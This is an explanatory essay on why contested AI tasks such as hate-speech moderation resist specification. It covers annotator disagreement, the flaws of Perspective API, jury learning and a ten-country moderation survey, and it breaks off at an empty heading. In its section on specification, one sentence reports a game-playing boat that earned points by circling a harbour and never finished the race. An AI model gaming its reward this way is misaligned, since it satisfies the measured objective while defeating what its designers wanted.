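# Why some AI behaviours resist specification by agreement: content moderation, translation and recommendation across diverse populations

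## What it means to specify an AI behaviour, and how agreement fails

A specification states what a system must do, precisely enough that someone can check whether a given output complies. Engineers write specifications for brakes, bridges and payroll software, but they find it much harder to write them for some tasks that companies now give to AI systems. Social media companies use AI to decide which posts to remove (content moderation) and which to show first (recommendation). Translation software has to pick one rendering of a sentence that allows several. These tasks are contested, meaning that informed people disagree about which output is correct.

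Sorting doesn't have this problem. The specification for a program that sorts a list of numbers in ascending order has two conditions. Each number in the output must be at least as large as the one before it, and the output must contain exactly the numbers in the input. Without the second condition, a program that always returned an empty list would pass. People agree on what ascending order means, and a few lines of code can check any output against both conditions.

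A hate speech filter receives a post and must return "remove" or "keep". A rule to remove every post that contains a word from a fixed list is as checkable as the rule for sorting, but few people would accept it. It would remove a post in which a victim quotes the abuse she received and keep a threat written in polite language. A rule against "posts that express hatred of a group" would win more support, but its supporters will apply it differently to the same post.

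Much of the research on specification deals with how to make a system do what its designer wants. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a briefing for policymakers, distinguishes what the designer wants (the ideal specification), the mathematical objective the designer writes (the design specification) and what the system does in use (the revealed specification). Its examples are mostly gaps between these levels. In one, a boat in a racing game learned to earn points by circling in a harbour, repeatedly catching fire, and never finished the race. The boat's designer knew what a good race looked like, but a hate speech filter that serves many countries has no single designer whose wishes define the ideal. Engineers could close every gap between the levels and still not have settled whose ideal the filter should follow.

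### Too complex to write down, or too contested to settle

In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) give two reasons why some tasks resist specification. They argue against general-purpose AI and for systems that do a few well-specified jobs, because engineers can test such systems, and sometimes prove them correct, before anyone relies on them. But they concede that content recommendation, email drafting and translation are extremely hard to specify.

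One reason is complexity. The Kolmogorov-Solomonoff complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. For a specification, that program is a checker that determines whether any given system complies. El-Mhamdi and colleagues report a conjecture that for many tasks this checker would be more than a million lines long. They cite as an illustration the European Union's AI Act, which fills 144 pages and is still far from a formal specification.

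The million-line figure comes without a derivation, and the formal definition is stricter than necessary for the argument. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it has a given behaviour, such as sorting correctly. Checking outputs one at a time avoids that obstacle. The informal point that some rules are too long for anyone to write out still holds.

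The other reason is that some specifications are extremely hard to agree on, such as those for content moderation, text autocompletion, unbiased image generation and, again, recommendation. How hard a specification is to agree on doesn't always depend on how complex it is. Browser makers work from the enormously complex standards that define web pages, whereas people would fight over every entry in a simple list of banned words.

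Machine learning has made it much easier to specify complex behaviours, but has done very little for behaviours people disagree about. Instead of writing out the whole rule, designers can collect examples that people have labelled and train a model to imitate the labels. This works for finding traffic lights in photographs because the people who label the photographs give nearly the same answers. Where labellers disagree, the training data contains their disagreement, and a larger model will only learn it more exactly. Formal proof does not help either. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that could let a company prove it trained a model only on lawful data, without disclosing the data. No such proof could cover "correct" hate speech moderation (the quotation marks are theirs), because a proof needs a specification.

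Their case about disagreement contains three claims. People disagree about the specification, nobody knows how preferences about it are distributed across the population, and a person may not know which specification he or she would prefer. If only the first claim were true, a company could at least learn whether a rule offends two per cent of its users or half of them. If the second were also true but people knew their own preferences, a good survey would reveal the distribution. If people do not know their own preferences, even a perfect survey records answers that may be different next month.

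El-Mhamdi and colleagues conclude from this that a choice of specification "may seem premature and inappropriate". They word this cautiously and leave open whether waiting would be better than adopting a provisional rule. They propose specified governance, which means specifying the procedure by which people choose and amend the rules, as a constitution does for laws. Hoang's own association, Tournesol, is trying this out on recommendation.

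### Four sources of differing answers

The paper offers no data for its three claims, but a large body of research on annotators, the people who label examples for training or testing a model, bears on all of them. This research also complicates the claim that people disagree, because two annotators can give different labels without disagreeing about anything important.

*Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023) sorts the reasons annotators disagree into four groups. The first is mistakes, such as when an annotator in the study marked a harmless tweet about art across the world as offensive. The second is missing context. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a slur that its targets have reclaimed, where the right label depends on who wrote the post but the annotator sees only the text. The third is ambiguous wording, which the same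 paper illustrates with the phrase "Berlin decided". An annotator could mark Berlin as a place or an organisation, unless the instructions cover cities that stand for governments. The fourth is conflicting values. Two annotators can understand a tweet that calls Black Lives Matter a terrorist organisation the same way and still disagree about whether it is offensive.

More information resolves the disagreements in the mistake, slur and Berlin cases. The careless annotator looks again, someone identifies the author, and the project manager adds a line to the instructions. Only the conflict of values remains, because the two annotators already know what the tweet means.

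Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, asked groups of people to rate the toxicity of online comments, using a tool that measured each person's uncertainty separately from disagreement within the group. Adding context cut ambiguity by 25.7% for the tenth of comments that people found most ambiguous. But when every comment came with added context, disagreement between people rose by 3.54%. A natural reading is that some raters had hedged because they did not know what a comment meant, and disagreed once they knew. In a separate test, people deliberated over disputed comments and wrote new guidelines. The guidelines reduced the sharpest disagreements by 11.2% for toxicity and by 22.2% for a less charged task, rating how similar two words are.

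However, guidelines can produce matching labels without changing anyone's mind. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) draws on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. It proposes retraining careless annotators, rewriting unclear instructions, and reprocessing or dropping items that lack information. It also proposes better instructions for items that depend on personal values. Those instructions will often raise agreement, but the annotators are then reporting the judgement of whoever wrote them, and the conflict has moved to the drafting stage. Harvey and colleagues warn against treating agreement as proof that a label is right, since annotators can all follow the same flawed assumption.

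Annotators can disagree because their values differ, but also for other reasons. Sandri and colleagues had a linguist identify the main reason for disagreement on each of 2,574 tweets that had split annotators. Subjectivity, their term for the effect of an annotator's identity, beliefs and background, was the main reason for 1,699 tweets. Ambiguity accounted for 503, missing information for 360 and carelessness for 12.

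That two-thirds share is limited evidence, because the dataset's makers had already screened out careless workers and about 40% of the tweets had more than one plausible reason. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) raises the more serious objection that the linguist inferred personal bias from the text, for instance from a divisive topic, rather than from facts about the annotators. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) applied the same categories to 692 posts that annotators in different countries had labelled differently, and found ambiguity more common than subjectivity, at 44.3% against 37.5%.

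Better evidence comes from HateXplain, a dataset in which three annotators label each post as hate speech, offensive or normal and highlight the words that decided their label. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) found that annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. They then compared pairs of annotators who had split between "hate speech" and "offensive" on the same post. In 58.2% of these pairs, the words both annotators highlighted made up at least half of all the words either highlighted, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. This overlap is evidence against carelessness, which should have led them to highlight different words. These annotators saw largely the same evidence but set different thresholds for hate speech. Muhumuza and colleagues admit that, with three annotators per post, some two-to-one splits may still be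 misreadings, and that they cannot tell cultural differences from personal quirks.

Hiring more annotators does not make such splits disappear. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) recounts Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's finding that disagreement persists as ratings accumulate, even on a task that sounds like logic, judging whether one sentence follows from another. The statistical analysis in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) is more equivocal, because its result depends partly on an assumption that the data cannot settle. If each annotator's own considered view is the standard, disagreement mostly reflects stable tendencies of individual annotators, and more data would not resolve it. If the analysis instead assumes one shared right answer, the ambiguity of the item explains much more of the disagreement.

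### Preferences that nobody has counted, or that nobody holds

The distribution of preferences is unknown partly because the people who collect the data often discard it. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which annotators compared answers from AI models. More than 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. Yet major public datasets of this kind keep only one annotator's label or merge several labels into one, so nobody can recover how many people preferred the other answer. Complete records would help, but they would describe a small group of hired annotators, not the reference population whose preferences the system is supposed to reflect.

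Whether people know their own preferred specification is harder to study. One modest test is to ask the same person the same question twice. Abercrombie and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, had 16 annotators label 50 items in each of four language tasks and then label them again two weeks later. Annotators repeated their own earlier label on whether a post was offensive 74.4% of the time, only about six percentage points more often than two different annotators agreed with each other (68.3%). The study was small, it used items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, and some of the inconsistency was probably due to inattention. The result still counts against the idea that each annotator applies a settled rule.

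Abercrombie and colleagues had hoped to use these repeat answers to distinguish conflicts of value from ambiguity, expecting people with firm values to repeat a label and confused people to waver. The experiment did not support this theory. Two trained researchers who tried to sort the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward also agreed poorly, scoring 0.26 on the offensive posts, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The four sources of differing answers are distinct in concept, but it is hard to tell which of them lies behind a particular disputed post, so anyone who claims that a dispute is about values should have to show how they know.

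*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) offers an explanation for the wavering. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.) Decades of survey research and psychology show that people answer questions on which they hold no opinion, and that they form judgements on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. If that holds for questions about hate speech or news feeds, the problem is worse than El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest. People who do not know which specification they prefer might find out by reflecting, but some people may have no preference to find.

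### Disagreement in the Singapore Consensus

Researchers who set priorities for AI safety now treat disagreement about AI behaviour as permanent. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) lists such priorities from an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It separates verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"). Both questions are easy to answer for a sorting program, but the validation question can't be answered for a hate speech filter until someone says for whom the system should be right.

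The *Singapore Consensus* describes aligning a system with even one person as difficult, because a person's preferences change, depend on context and sometimes contradict each other. It calls disagreement between people "a fundamentally unsolvable problem" without giving an argument. The phrase probably means only that no output will satisfy everyone, because the paper goes straight on to ways of managing disagreement that people accept as fair, such as voting. It also recommends social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. But Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of modest-looking fairness conditions.

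The 2026 edition again calls the problem unsolvable and lists "pluralistic and legal alignment" among its research priorities. Pluralistic alignment means building systems that balance different viewpoints in ways people accept, and legal alignment means studying how specifications can respect the law. The edition also warns of "pluralism washing", in which a developer adopts technical methods for representing many viewpoints while deeper questions of bias and power over the system go unaddressed.

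## Perspective API and the attempt to define toxicity once for everyone

In 2017 Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, released Perspective API, a free service that scores how toxic text is. A website sends a comment and gets back a number between 0 and 1 in about a tenth of a second. At its peak the service handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers such as the *New York Times* and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. Jigsaw will shut it down on 31 December 2026. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives falling demand for a standalone tool as one reason and offers users no direct help in moving to a replacement.

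For most of a decade, newspapers, researchers and AI companies relied on one company's definition of toxicity, applied in 18 languages. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) examines the harm caused by this reliance, based on a review of 241 papers that used or studied the tool. Some of the faults it identifies are engineering mistakes that a more careful company could have avoided, but others would affect any tool that gives one answer to a question on which people disagree.

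### From a comment to a score

Perspective is a model trained on comments that annotators labelled. It processes only the first 501 characters of a text. It gets no information about who wrote the comment, whom the writer was addressing or what came before, so an insult between old friends receives the same score as the same insult between strangers. Besides the toxicity score, it returns scores for narrower attributes, such as threat, insult and profanity. Users pick a threshold, for example 0.7, and treat everything above it as toxic.

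Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, unlike real comment sections. A score of 0.8 does not mean that a comment has an 80% chance of being toxic, or that 80% of readers would object to it. Suppose four out of five comments scoring 0.8 in that dataset were toxic, which is odds of 4 to 1. On a site where only 5% of comments are toxic, the starting odds are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1, so the same score would mean odds of 4 to 19, or a chance of about 17%.

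Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make people leave a discussion". Hartmann and colleagues found that the annotation scheme joined these criteria with "or" instead of "and". Annotators could label a mock insult between teammates toxic because it was rude, even if nobody would leave over it. They could also label a courteous but graphic account of an operation toxic because they expected it to make people leave. As a result, the model learned a broader concept than the one Jigsaw had described to its users.

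Better instructions would have closed that gap, but they can't fix another problem with the public definition. Whether a comment will make people leave depends on who is reading, and the definition doesn't specify a reference population. A comment that drives one reader away may keep another one arguing. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent there, and a study in which toxic conversations on Twitter had larger reply trees.

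### How one definition became the standard

Perspective arrived when platforms badly needed a tool like it. A 2017 German law required them to remove clearly illegal content, and human moderators could not read everything. Perspective was free, easy to use and backed by Google, and Jigsaw documented it better than most companies document their tools. Jigsaw also supplied datasets and public competitions that other researchers built on. Once some studies had used the scores, later researchers had a good reason to use them too, because their results would then be comparable.

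None of these reasons for adopting Perspective is evidence that it measured toxicity well. Of the 241 papers, 83 evaluated the tool. The test labels often came from Jigsaw's own annotation scheme, and in those cases a good result showed only that the model had learned the scheme. When the labels recorded something else, such as hate speech, the result showed how closely Perspective's scores tracked that instead. Neither kind of test could show that Jigsaw's definition of toxicity was a good one. Another 140 papers used Perspective as a research instrument: 50 to study online discussion, 29 to filter training text for language models, and 61 to evaluate language models.

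Jigsaw also retrained Perspective's model while people were using it, without version numbers or a list of changes. Hartmann and colleagues describe a case in which researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark of text openings that tests whether a language model will continue them with toxic text. Under the newer version of Perspective, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by a net 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of the 37 models in another widely used benchmark. Jigsaw had good reasons to retrain, since slurs and coded language change, but a researcher comparing scores from different years could not tell whether the language models had improved or the definition of toxicity had changed.

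Google and DeepMind reported using Perspective to score the text they had collected and remove what it flagged before training their models. Other researchers then used Perspective to grade language models. The tool flags too much African-American English, too many posts by and about LGBTQ people and too many reclaimed slurs, so a filter built on it removes a disproportionate share of such text. If the same tool then grades the model, the grade will not reveal what is missing, because the grading has the same errors as the filter.

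Hartmann and colleagues call their work a position paper and have not measured how large this effect is in any deployed model. They also concede that Perspective's faults are unusually well known because Jigsaw published so much about it, including its own finding that the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Closed competitors may be worse. In real-world tests, Perspective did poorly at detecting hate speech but still beat the academic models. There is strong evidence, though, for their narrower point that Jigsaw's early definition became the common measure because everyone else was using it, and that the people who relied on it never established whom it suited.

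### Five annotators and one label

Even with careful documentation, Jigsaw would have had to decide what to do when annotators disagree. If three annotators call the Reddit comment "Kids with hoodies are going to be our future criminals" toxic and two do not, the usual procedure is to take the majority vote and record the comment as toxic.

That record no longer shows that the vote was close, and it would look the same if all five annotators had agreed. It also leaves out who the two dissenters were and whether they had anything in common. A model that learns from the record and outputs "toxic" matches three of the five annotators, or 60%, while one that outputs "not toxic" matches 40%. With only these two labels available, no model can match more than 60% of these annotators, whatever its size or amount of training data. A standard test would still count "toxic" as fully correct, because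 it compares the model's output with the recorded majority label.

The loss is easy to miss in results for a whole dataset. Suppose five annotators each label the same 100 comments, agreeing unanimously on 80 and splitting three to two on 20. A model that reproduces every majority label scores 100% on the standard test, but it matches only 460 of the 500 individual judgements, or 92%, and every mismatch is on a contested comment. If dissent is spread evenly, the model agrees with each annotator on 92 comments. If the same two people are outvoted every time, it agrees with them on only 80 comments and with the other three on all 100. The average is 92% in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the mismatches are shared among all the annotators or concentrated on a few.

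One fix is to keep the annotators' vote count and train the model to output 0.6 for the hoodie comment. Hartmann and colleagues want any successor to Perspective to do something like this, so that the score reflects how far people agree. This would represent the annotators' judgments more accurately, and a site could send close cases to a moderator. The moderator would still have to remove the comment or leave it up, and either choice would go against some of the annotators.

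### How much of the disagreement is real

A three-to-two split may overstate the real disagreement, because the two dissenters may simply have slipped. The repeat-labelling experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues showed that annotators often contradict their own earlier answers. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to subtract these slips. It defines a person's primary label as the one they would give most often if asked about the same item many times, then estimates how often people depart from it.

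The estimate comes from annotators who happened to label the same item twice. If an annotator departs from their primary label with probability p, and there are two possible labels, they contradict themselves with probability 2p(1 − p), the chance that exactly one of the two answers is a departure. Jigsaw had released a dataset of 1.8 million comments, each labelled by four to ten people, with about 100,000 such repeats. On comments that 55% to 60% of annotators had called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives a p of 0.176.

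Gordon and colleagues apply this to a comment that six annotators called toxic and four did not. They estimate that 54% of the labels are primary labels of "toxic", 28% are primary labels of "not toxic" and 18% are slips. Without the slips, the split is roughly 65 to 35. The hoodie comment was split in the same proportions, so the share of annotators that a single label could match would rise from 60% to about 65%. After this correction for carelessness, about a third of the annotators still disagree with the majority.

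The correction sharply lowered reported performance. The usual measure, ROC AUC, is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen non-toxic one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfection gives 1. The best published models scored 0.95 against majority labels, which made the problem look nearly solved. Gordon and colleagues then compared a hypothetical model that always outputs the majority's label with each person's primary label, and it scored 0.73. A real model's score fell from 0.973 on the standard test to 0.726 after the correction.

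The exact ceiling depends on how one estimates the slips, and a second method put it at .81. It applies to models that output only a verdict. A model that ranked comments by the share of people who object could do somewhat better on this measure, though a platform would then have to turn the ranking into verdicts. The same correction made little difference on a task where people agree, identifying which meaning of an ambiguous word a sentence uses. The ideal model still matched 99.7% of primary labels on that task. The models in this study are now old, but the ceiling comes from the labels, so it would also apply to a newer model that gives one verdict per comment.

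### Choosing whose judgement counts

If no label can satisfy everyone, it matters who disagrees with it. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar et al., 2021) reports how 17,280 people in the United States rated 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, with five people rating each comment. The hoodie comment comes from this dataset. All five raters gave the same rating on only 15% of the comments. The researchers deliberately left out most harmless material, so this figure does not show how often people would agree about comments on an ordinary website.

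Toxicity ratings varied with the rater's background. The odds that LGBTQ raters would call a random comment toxic were 1.64 times those of other raters. For people to whom religion was very important, the odds were 1.84 times those of people to whom it was unimportant. Having been a target of toxic comments multiplied the odds by 1.48, while having only witnessed them multiplied the odds by 0.78. Men and women did not differ significantly, nor did liberals and conservatives.

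Kumar and colleagues' raters agreed with Perspective on only about half of the comments it had scored at 0.9 or above. Many of the disagreements involved friendly swearing. The comment "holy shit, you are perfect!" scored 0.83, but no rater found it toxic. A better model would avoid this error, but it could not settle whether a platform should take down a comment that people agree is toxic. Thirty per cent of the participants would not have removed any of the comments they saw from the internet, and one in ten of these people had rated at least one comment "extremely toxic".

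Kumar and colleagues also tried giving each person a separate threshold on Perspective's score. Average accuracy was 0.68, up from 0.37 with one threshold for everyone. They seem to have chosen and tested each threshold on the same twenty or so comments, so the gain is probably overstated. Separate thresholds for demographic groups, such as age bands or religious and non-religious raters, improved accuracy by at most about a fifth. People within a group evidently differ a great deal.

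*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) applies findings like these in a system that models each annotator in the dataset. The person who deploys it specifies the make-up of a twelve-person jury, for instance six men and six women divided evenly among racial groups. The system draws matching annotators at random, predicts how each would rate a new comment and combines the predictions into a verdict. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up and reports the median verdict. It can also search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

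The jury model predicted individuals' ratings fairly well. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, its average error was 0.61 overall and 0.65 for Black annotators, compared with 0.90 and 1.12 for an ordinary model. A version given only each person's demographic groups had an average error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from modelling individuals. Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators from online communities to compose juries. The juries that the researchers could analyse had 2.9 times the non-White representation of the original annotators, and they changed 14% of the verdicts.

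Eighteen moderators, all under 35, are too few to show how moderators in general would choose. The 14% does show that the choice of jury matters, and ordinary majority voting makes that choice without anybody noticing. Jury learning makes the choice explicit but does not establish which jury is right, so a deployer could fill the jury with people who find nothing offensive. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge this when they say that the method represents progress "in the hands of a well-intentioned actor".

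### Why modelling each annotator helps in one study and hurts in another

Two studies from 2026 tested the idea of modelling individuals again and seem at first to contradict each other. In their study of HateXplain, Muhumuza and colleagues trained one model on majority labels and another on the proportions of the votes. A third model had a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged these outputs to produce its final prediction.

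The model trained on majority labels was right on 80.1% of the posts on which annotators agreed and 57.9% of the disputed ones, a gap of 22 points. Training on vote proportions made almost no difference. Modelling each annotator widened the gap to 28 points, with 82.6% on agreed posts and 54.5% on disputed ones. On the 405 boundary cases, where annotators split only between "hate speech" and "offensive", accuracy fell from 59.5% to 55.3%. On disputed posts labelled "offensive", it fell from 45.4% to 24.5%.

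These figures need careful reading because a prediction counts as right only if it matches the recorded label. When annotators split two to one on a post, one in three rejects that label, so a low score partly reflects their disagreement. Muhumuza and colleagues admit that averaging the outputs also defeats much of the purpose of modelling people separately, because it can hide a minority view that one output has learned. They could not test jury learning because HateXplain does not record who its annotators were.

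The models' confidence may matter more in practice. On the boundary cases each model got wrong, average confidence was 0.71 for the model trained on majority labels and 0.50 for the model with separate outputs. A moderator who saw only the first model's classifications would have little warning that people had been split on these posts. With the second model, the moderator could at least use the lower confidence to flag such posts for a person to check.

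The other study, *PLURIHARMS*, produced a dataset about requests to AI systems instead of social media posts. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had an AI model write requests that ranged from harmless to plainly dangerous, and picked 150, favouring borderline cases. One hundred people in the United States each rated how harmful all 150 requests were on a scale from 0 to 100. The raters disagreed most about requests in the middle and upper-middle of the range, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm.

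Individual modelling helped here. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, one person's ratings of 100 requests and had it predict that person's ratings of 50 more. The average error was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. With everyone's average ratings instead, the error was 0.25, about the same as with no ratings. GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4.1 at predicting individuals' ratings.

Knowing a rater's background was much less useful. Demographic and psychological traits together explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when Li and colleagues allowed traits to combine. Features of the requests explained 27.3%. Some effects of background also differ between studies. People with more education gave lower harm ratings in PluriHarms, whereas Kumar and colleagues found that people with advanced degrees were more likely to call a comment toxic. The two studies used different material,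 and 100 raters from one country are a small sample, but these results should discourage a company that hoped to represent everyone by recruiting the right demographic mix. Neither study provides evidence about raters in other countries.

The two results are compatible because the models did different tasks. In PluriHarms, the model gave a separate answer for each person, and Li and colleagues checked it against that person's own rating. In HateXplain, the model had to merge its predicted opinions into one verdict, which brought the conflict back. Modelling individuals may work well for a filter that hides comments from one reader at a time, but it doesn't settle whether a platform should delete a post for everybody.

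### Classifiers that follow a written policy

Perspective's users could not change its definition of toxicity, but some newer classifiers let users write their own. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models, released that October, which anyone can download and run. Each model takes a written policy and a piece of content, and returns a verdict with the reasoning behind it. An ordinary classifier learns a policy only from examples that people labelled under it, so changing a rule means retraining the classifier. A deployer of gpt-oss-safeguard can instead edit the written policy and run the model again.

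This would have prevented the mismatch between Jigsaw's "and" and its annotators' "or", because users can read the same policy the model receives. It also lets communities set different policies. In OpenAI's examples, a gaming forum writes one on posts about cheating and a review site writes one on fake reviews.

A written policy still needs interpretation. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which the models received several policies at once and had to match OpenAI's reference labels on all of them. The larger model did so for 46.3% of the items and the smaller one for 43.6%. Because a single mismatch fails the whole item, these figures are not comparable with ordinary accuracy. Scoring the models this way also requires someone to decide beforehand what each policy implies for each item. If two careful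 readers apply a policy differently to the same post, the reference label reflects only one of their readings, however consistently the model follows it.

The length of these models' reasoning might help find such posts. In *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026), 1,854 people and six reasoning models decided which of two invented social media posts was more likely to break a hate speech policy. When both posts contained the same slur, people took about 31% longer, and the models' reasoning grew by between 51% and 306%. A platform could therefore send the cases with the longest reasoning to human moderators. However, human response times and the length of the models' reasoning were closely linked across types of cases but only weakly linked for single decisions, with correlations of 0.15 to 0.19. Hesitation also doesn't measure disagreement, because two people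 can each decide at once and reach opposite verdicts.

OpenAI presents it as an advantage of gpt-oss-safeguard that "the developer always decides what policy to use". Hartmann and colleagues see this as part of the problem, because such models let whoever writes the prompt choose the definition, and nobody tracks prompt versions better than Jigsaw tracked its model versions. Both descriptions are accurate. As with stricter instructions for annotators, the disagreement has moved to the drafting stage, and how much that helps depends on who is subject to the policy. Someone who dislikes a gaming forum's rule on cheating can use another forum. A platform that serves many countries under a single policy is in much the same position as Jigsaw was, because whoever drafts the policy has to pick one definition for people who disagree about it.

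## One hateful post judged in ten countries

In *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026) asked 13,475 people in ten countries what platforms such as Facebook and X should do about the same hateful post. Each country had between 1,290 and 1,381 respondents.

The researchers adapted the post from an example that X, then called Twitter, had used to illustrate what its rules forbid. X's example attacked a religious group. In the survey version, the writer demands that "they" be punished and adds, "We are not doing enough to rid us of those filthy animals." The researchers avoided slang and local references and had professional translators translate the post into each country's main language.

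Each respondent was randomly assigned one of three versions, in which the post attacked a person for having a different ethnic group or skin colour, a different gender, or a different sexual orientation from the attacker. The text of the post stayed the same, so any systematic difference in the answers comes from the target. Respondents then chose between doing nothing, adding a warning label, reducing the post's visibility, removing the post, and suspending the account. The researchers counted the label and reduced visibility as soft moderation, and removal and suspension as hard moderation.

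### A majority in every country, with one exception

Most people wanted the post removed. Across the whole sample, 72.4% chose hard moderation and 6.9% chose to do nothing. With the three versions combined, hard moderation had a majority in all ten countries.

| Country | Hard moderation | Soft moderation | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 82.1% | 13.8% | 4.1% |
| Brazil | 81.1% | 15.1% | 3.7% |
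| South Africa | 80.0% | 16.4% | 3.6% |
| Germany | 73.2% | 20.5% | 6.3% |
| Australia | 71.3% | 20.7% | 8.0% |
| United Kingdom | 71.2% | 21.2% | 7.6% |
| Slovakia | 69.4% | 23.5% | 7.1% |
| Sweden | 66.3% | 23.5% | 10.2% |
| Greece | 66.0% | 27.4% | 6.6% |
| United States | 56.1% | 29.5% | 14.4% |

The target made little difference overall. Support for hard moderation was 74.2% when the post attacked someone's ethnicity, 71.9% for sexual orientation and 69.2% for gender, and only the gap between ethnicity and gender was statistically significant. The target mattered more to Americans, about 60% of whom wanted hard moderation for the ethnicity and sexual orientation versions, but only 47.9% for the gender version.

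Suppose a platform removes a post in any country where more than half of the people want hard moderation. It would remove the gender version in South Africa, where 83.7% wanted hard moderation, and leave the same post up in the United States. In both countries, the platform could truthfully say it had followed the majority.

This conflict is real but narrow, because a majority favoured hard moderation in the other 29 combinations of country and target. Only about 430 Americans saw the gender version, so the margin of error is nearly five percentage points either way, and the true American figure could be slightly above half.

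The American decision also depends on how the platform counts the answers. About 34% of Americans chose soft moderation for the gender version and 18.1% chose to do nothing, so hard moderation was still the most popular of the three categories. A platform that follows the largest group would remove the post, but one that orders the answers from lenient to strict and takes the middle one would label it or show it to fewer people. Someone has to choose between these rules, and the survey had no question about which to use.

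### Free speech values and politics

Before seeing the post, respondents placed themselves on a left-to-right political scale. They also marked their position on a scale from 0 (a strong preference for freedom of speech) to 100 (a strong preference for protection from the harm that speech might cause).

In eight of the ten countries, people on the right were less likely to want hard moderation. Theocharis and colleagues compared people at the 90th percentile of their own country's left-to-right range with people at the 10th, and found a difference of 14 percentage points in France and 24 in the United Kingdom. They found no clear difference in South Africa and Slovakia, so the American link between conservatism and dislike of moderation does not hold everywhere.

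Free speech values predicted people's answers in all ten countries. The same comparison on that scale showed a gap of 11 points in Slovakia and about 30 in Sweden and the United States. People who put protection from harm first mostly wanted hard moderation whatever their politics, while ideology mattered more among those who put free speech first.

The 30-point difference among Americans is larger than the 26-point difference between the American and French averages. The comparison is rough, because the first figure is the difference between people near opposite ends of a scale and the second is the difference between averages. Still, a separate rule for each country would leave much of the disagreement in place.

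These results are better evidence of a conflict of values than a linguist's guess about why annotators disagree, because the researchers asked people about their values directly. They are also a little unsurprising, since someone who has just said that preventing harm matters more than free speech has already partly answered the question about the post.

General values are a poor guide to how countries differ on a particular post. Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2025), in *What People Want from Platforms Isn’t What Musk and Zuckerberg Are Selling*, report each country's average position on the same scale. South Africans leaned furthest towards protection, at 56.3, and Swedes furthest towards free speech, at 37.4, with Greece at 41.8 and the United States at 42.4. Yet 66.3% of Swedes wanted hard moderation for the post, ten percentage points more than Americans. A company would conclude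 that Sweden needed the most permissive rule if it surveyed people about principles, but that the United States did if it showed them this post.

An earlier release from the same survey also shows broad agreement alongside national differences. According to the Technical University of Munich's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms* (2025), 79% of respondents overall and 63% of those in the United States thought platforms should remove incitements to violence. Only 17% overall thought users should be free to post offensive content to criticise particular groups, ranging from 9% in Brazil to 29% in the United States.

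People agreed much less about who should mainly be responsible for a safe environment on social media: 35% chose the platforms, 31% individual citizens and 30% governments. In Germany and France, 37% chose governments, compared with only 14% in Slovakia. These results bear on the proposal by El-Mhamdi and colleagues to seek agreement on a procedure when people cannot agree on outputs. For this post, at least, a clear majority agreed on the output, but no choice of who should be responsible came close to a majority. The evidence is indirect, because being responsible for safety isn't quite the same as writing the rules.

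### What an extreme post leaves out

Theocharis and colleagues deliberately chose an unmistakably hateful post, reasoning that if people disagree even about this, the disagreement is likely to be robust. That is a good argument that disagreement exists, but it gives little indication of how much people disagree about the posts that moderators find hard. I expect less agreement on milder or ambiguous posts, but the study did not include any. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026), a survey of content creators, used milder insults because creators seldom have to decide about severe hate speech, which platforms often remove automatically.

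Survey respondents also read that the post was an attack and why the attacker had chosen the victim, whereas a moderator often has only the text and must work out who "they" are. The survey did not name a specific group. "A different ethnic group" could mean a majority or a minority, so the small effect of the target does not show that people treat all named groups alike. The survey did not identify the sender either, and Theocharis and colleagues cite an experiment in which Americans were more tolerant of hateful speech from their own ideological side.

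All ten countries are democracies, and six are in Europe. None is in Asia or the Arab world, so the results do not show what social media users worldwide want.

### Whose preferences the percentages describe

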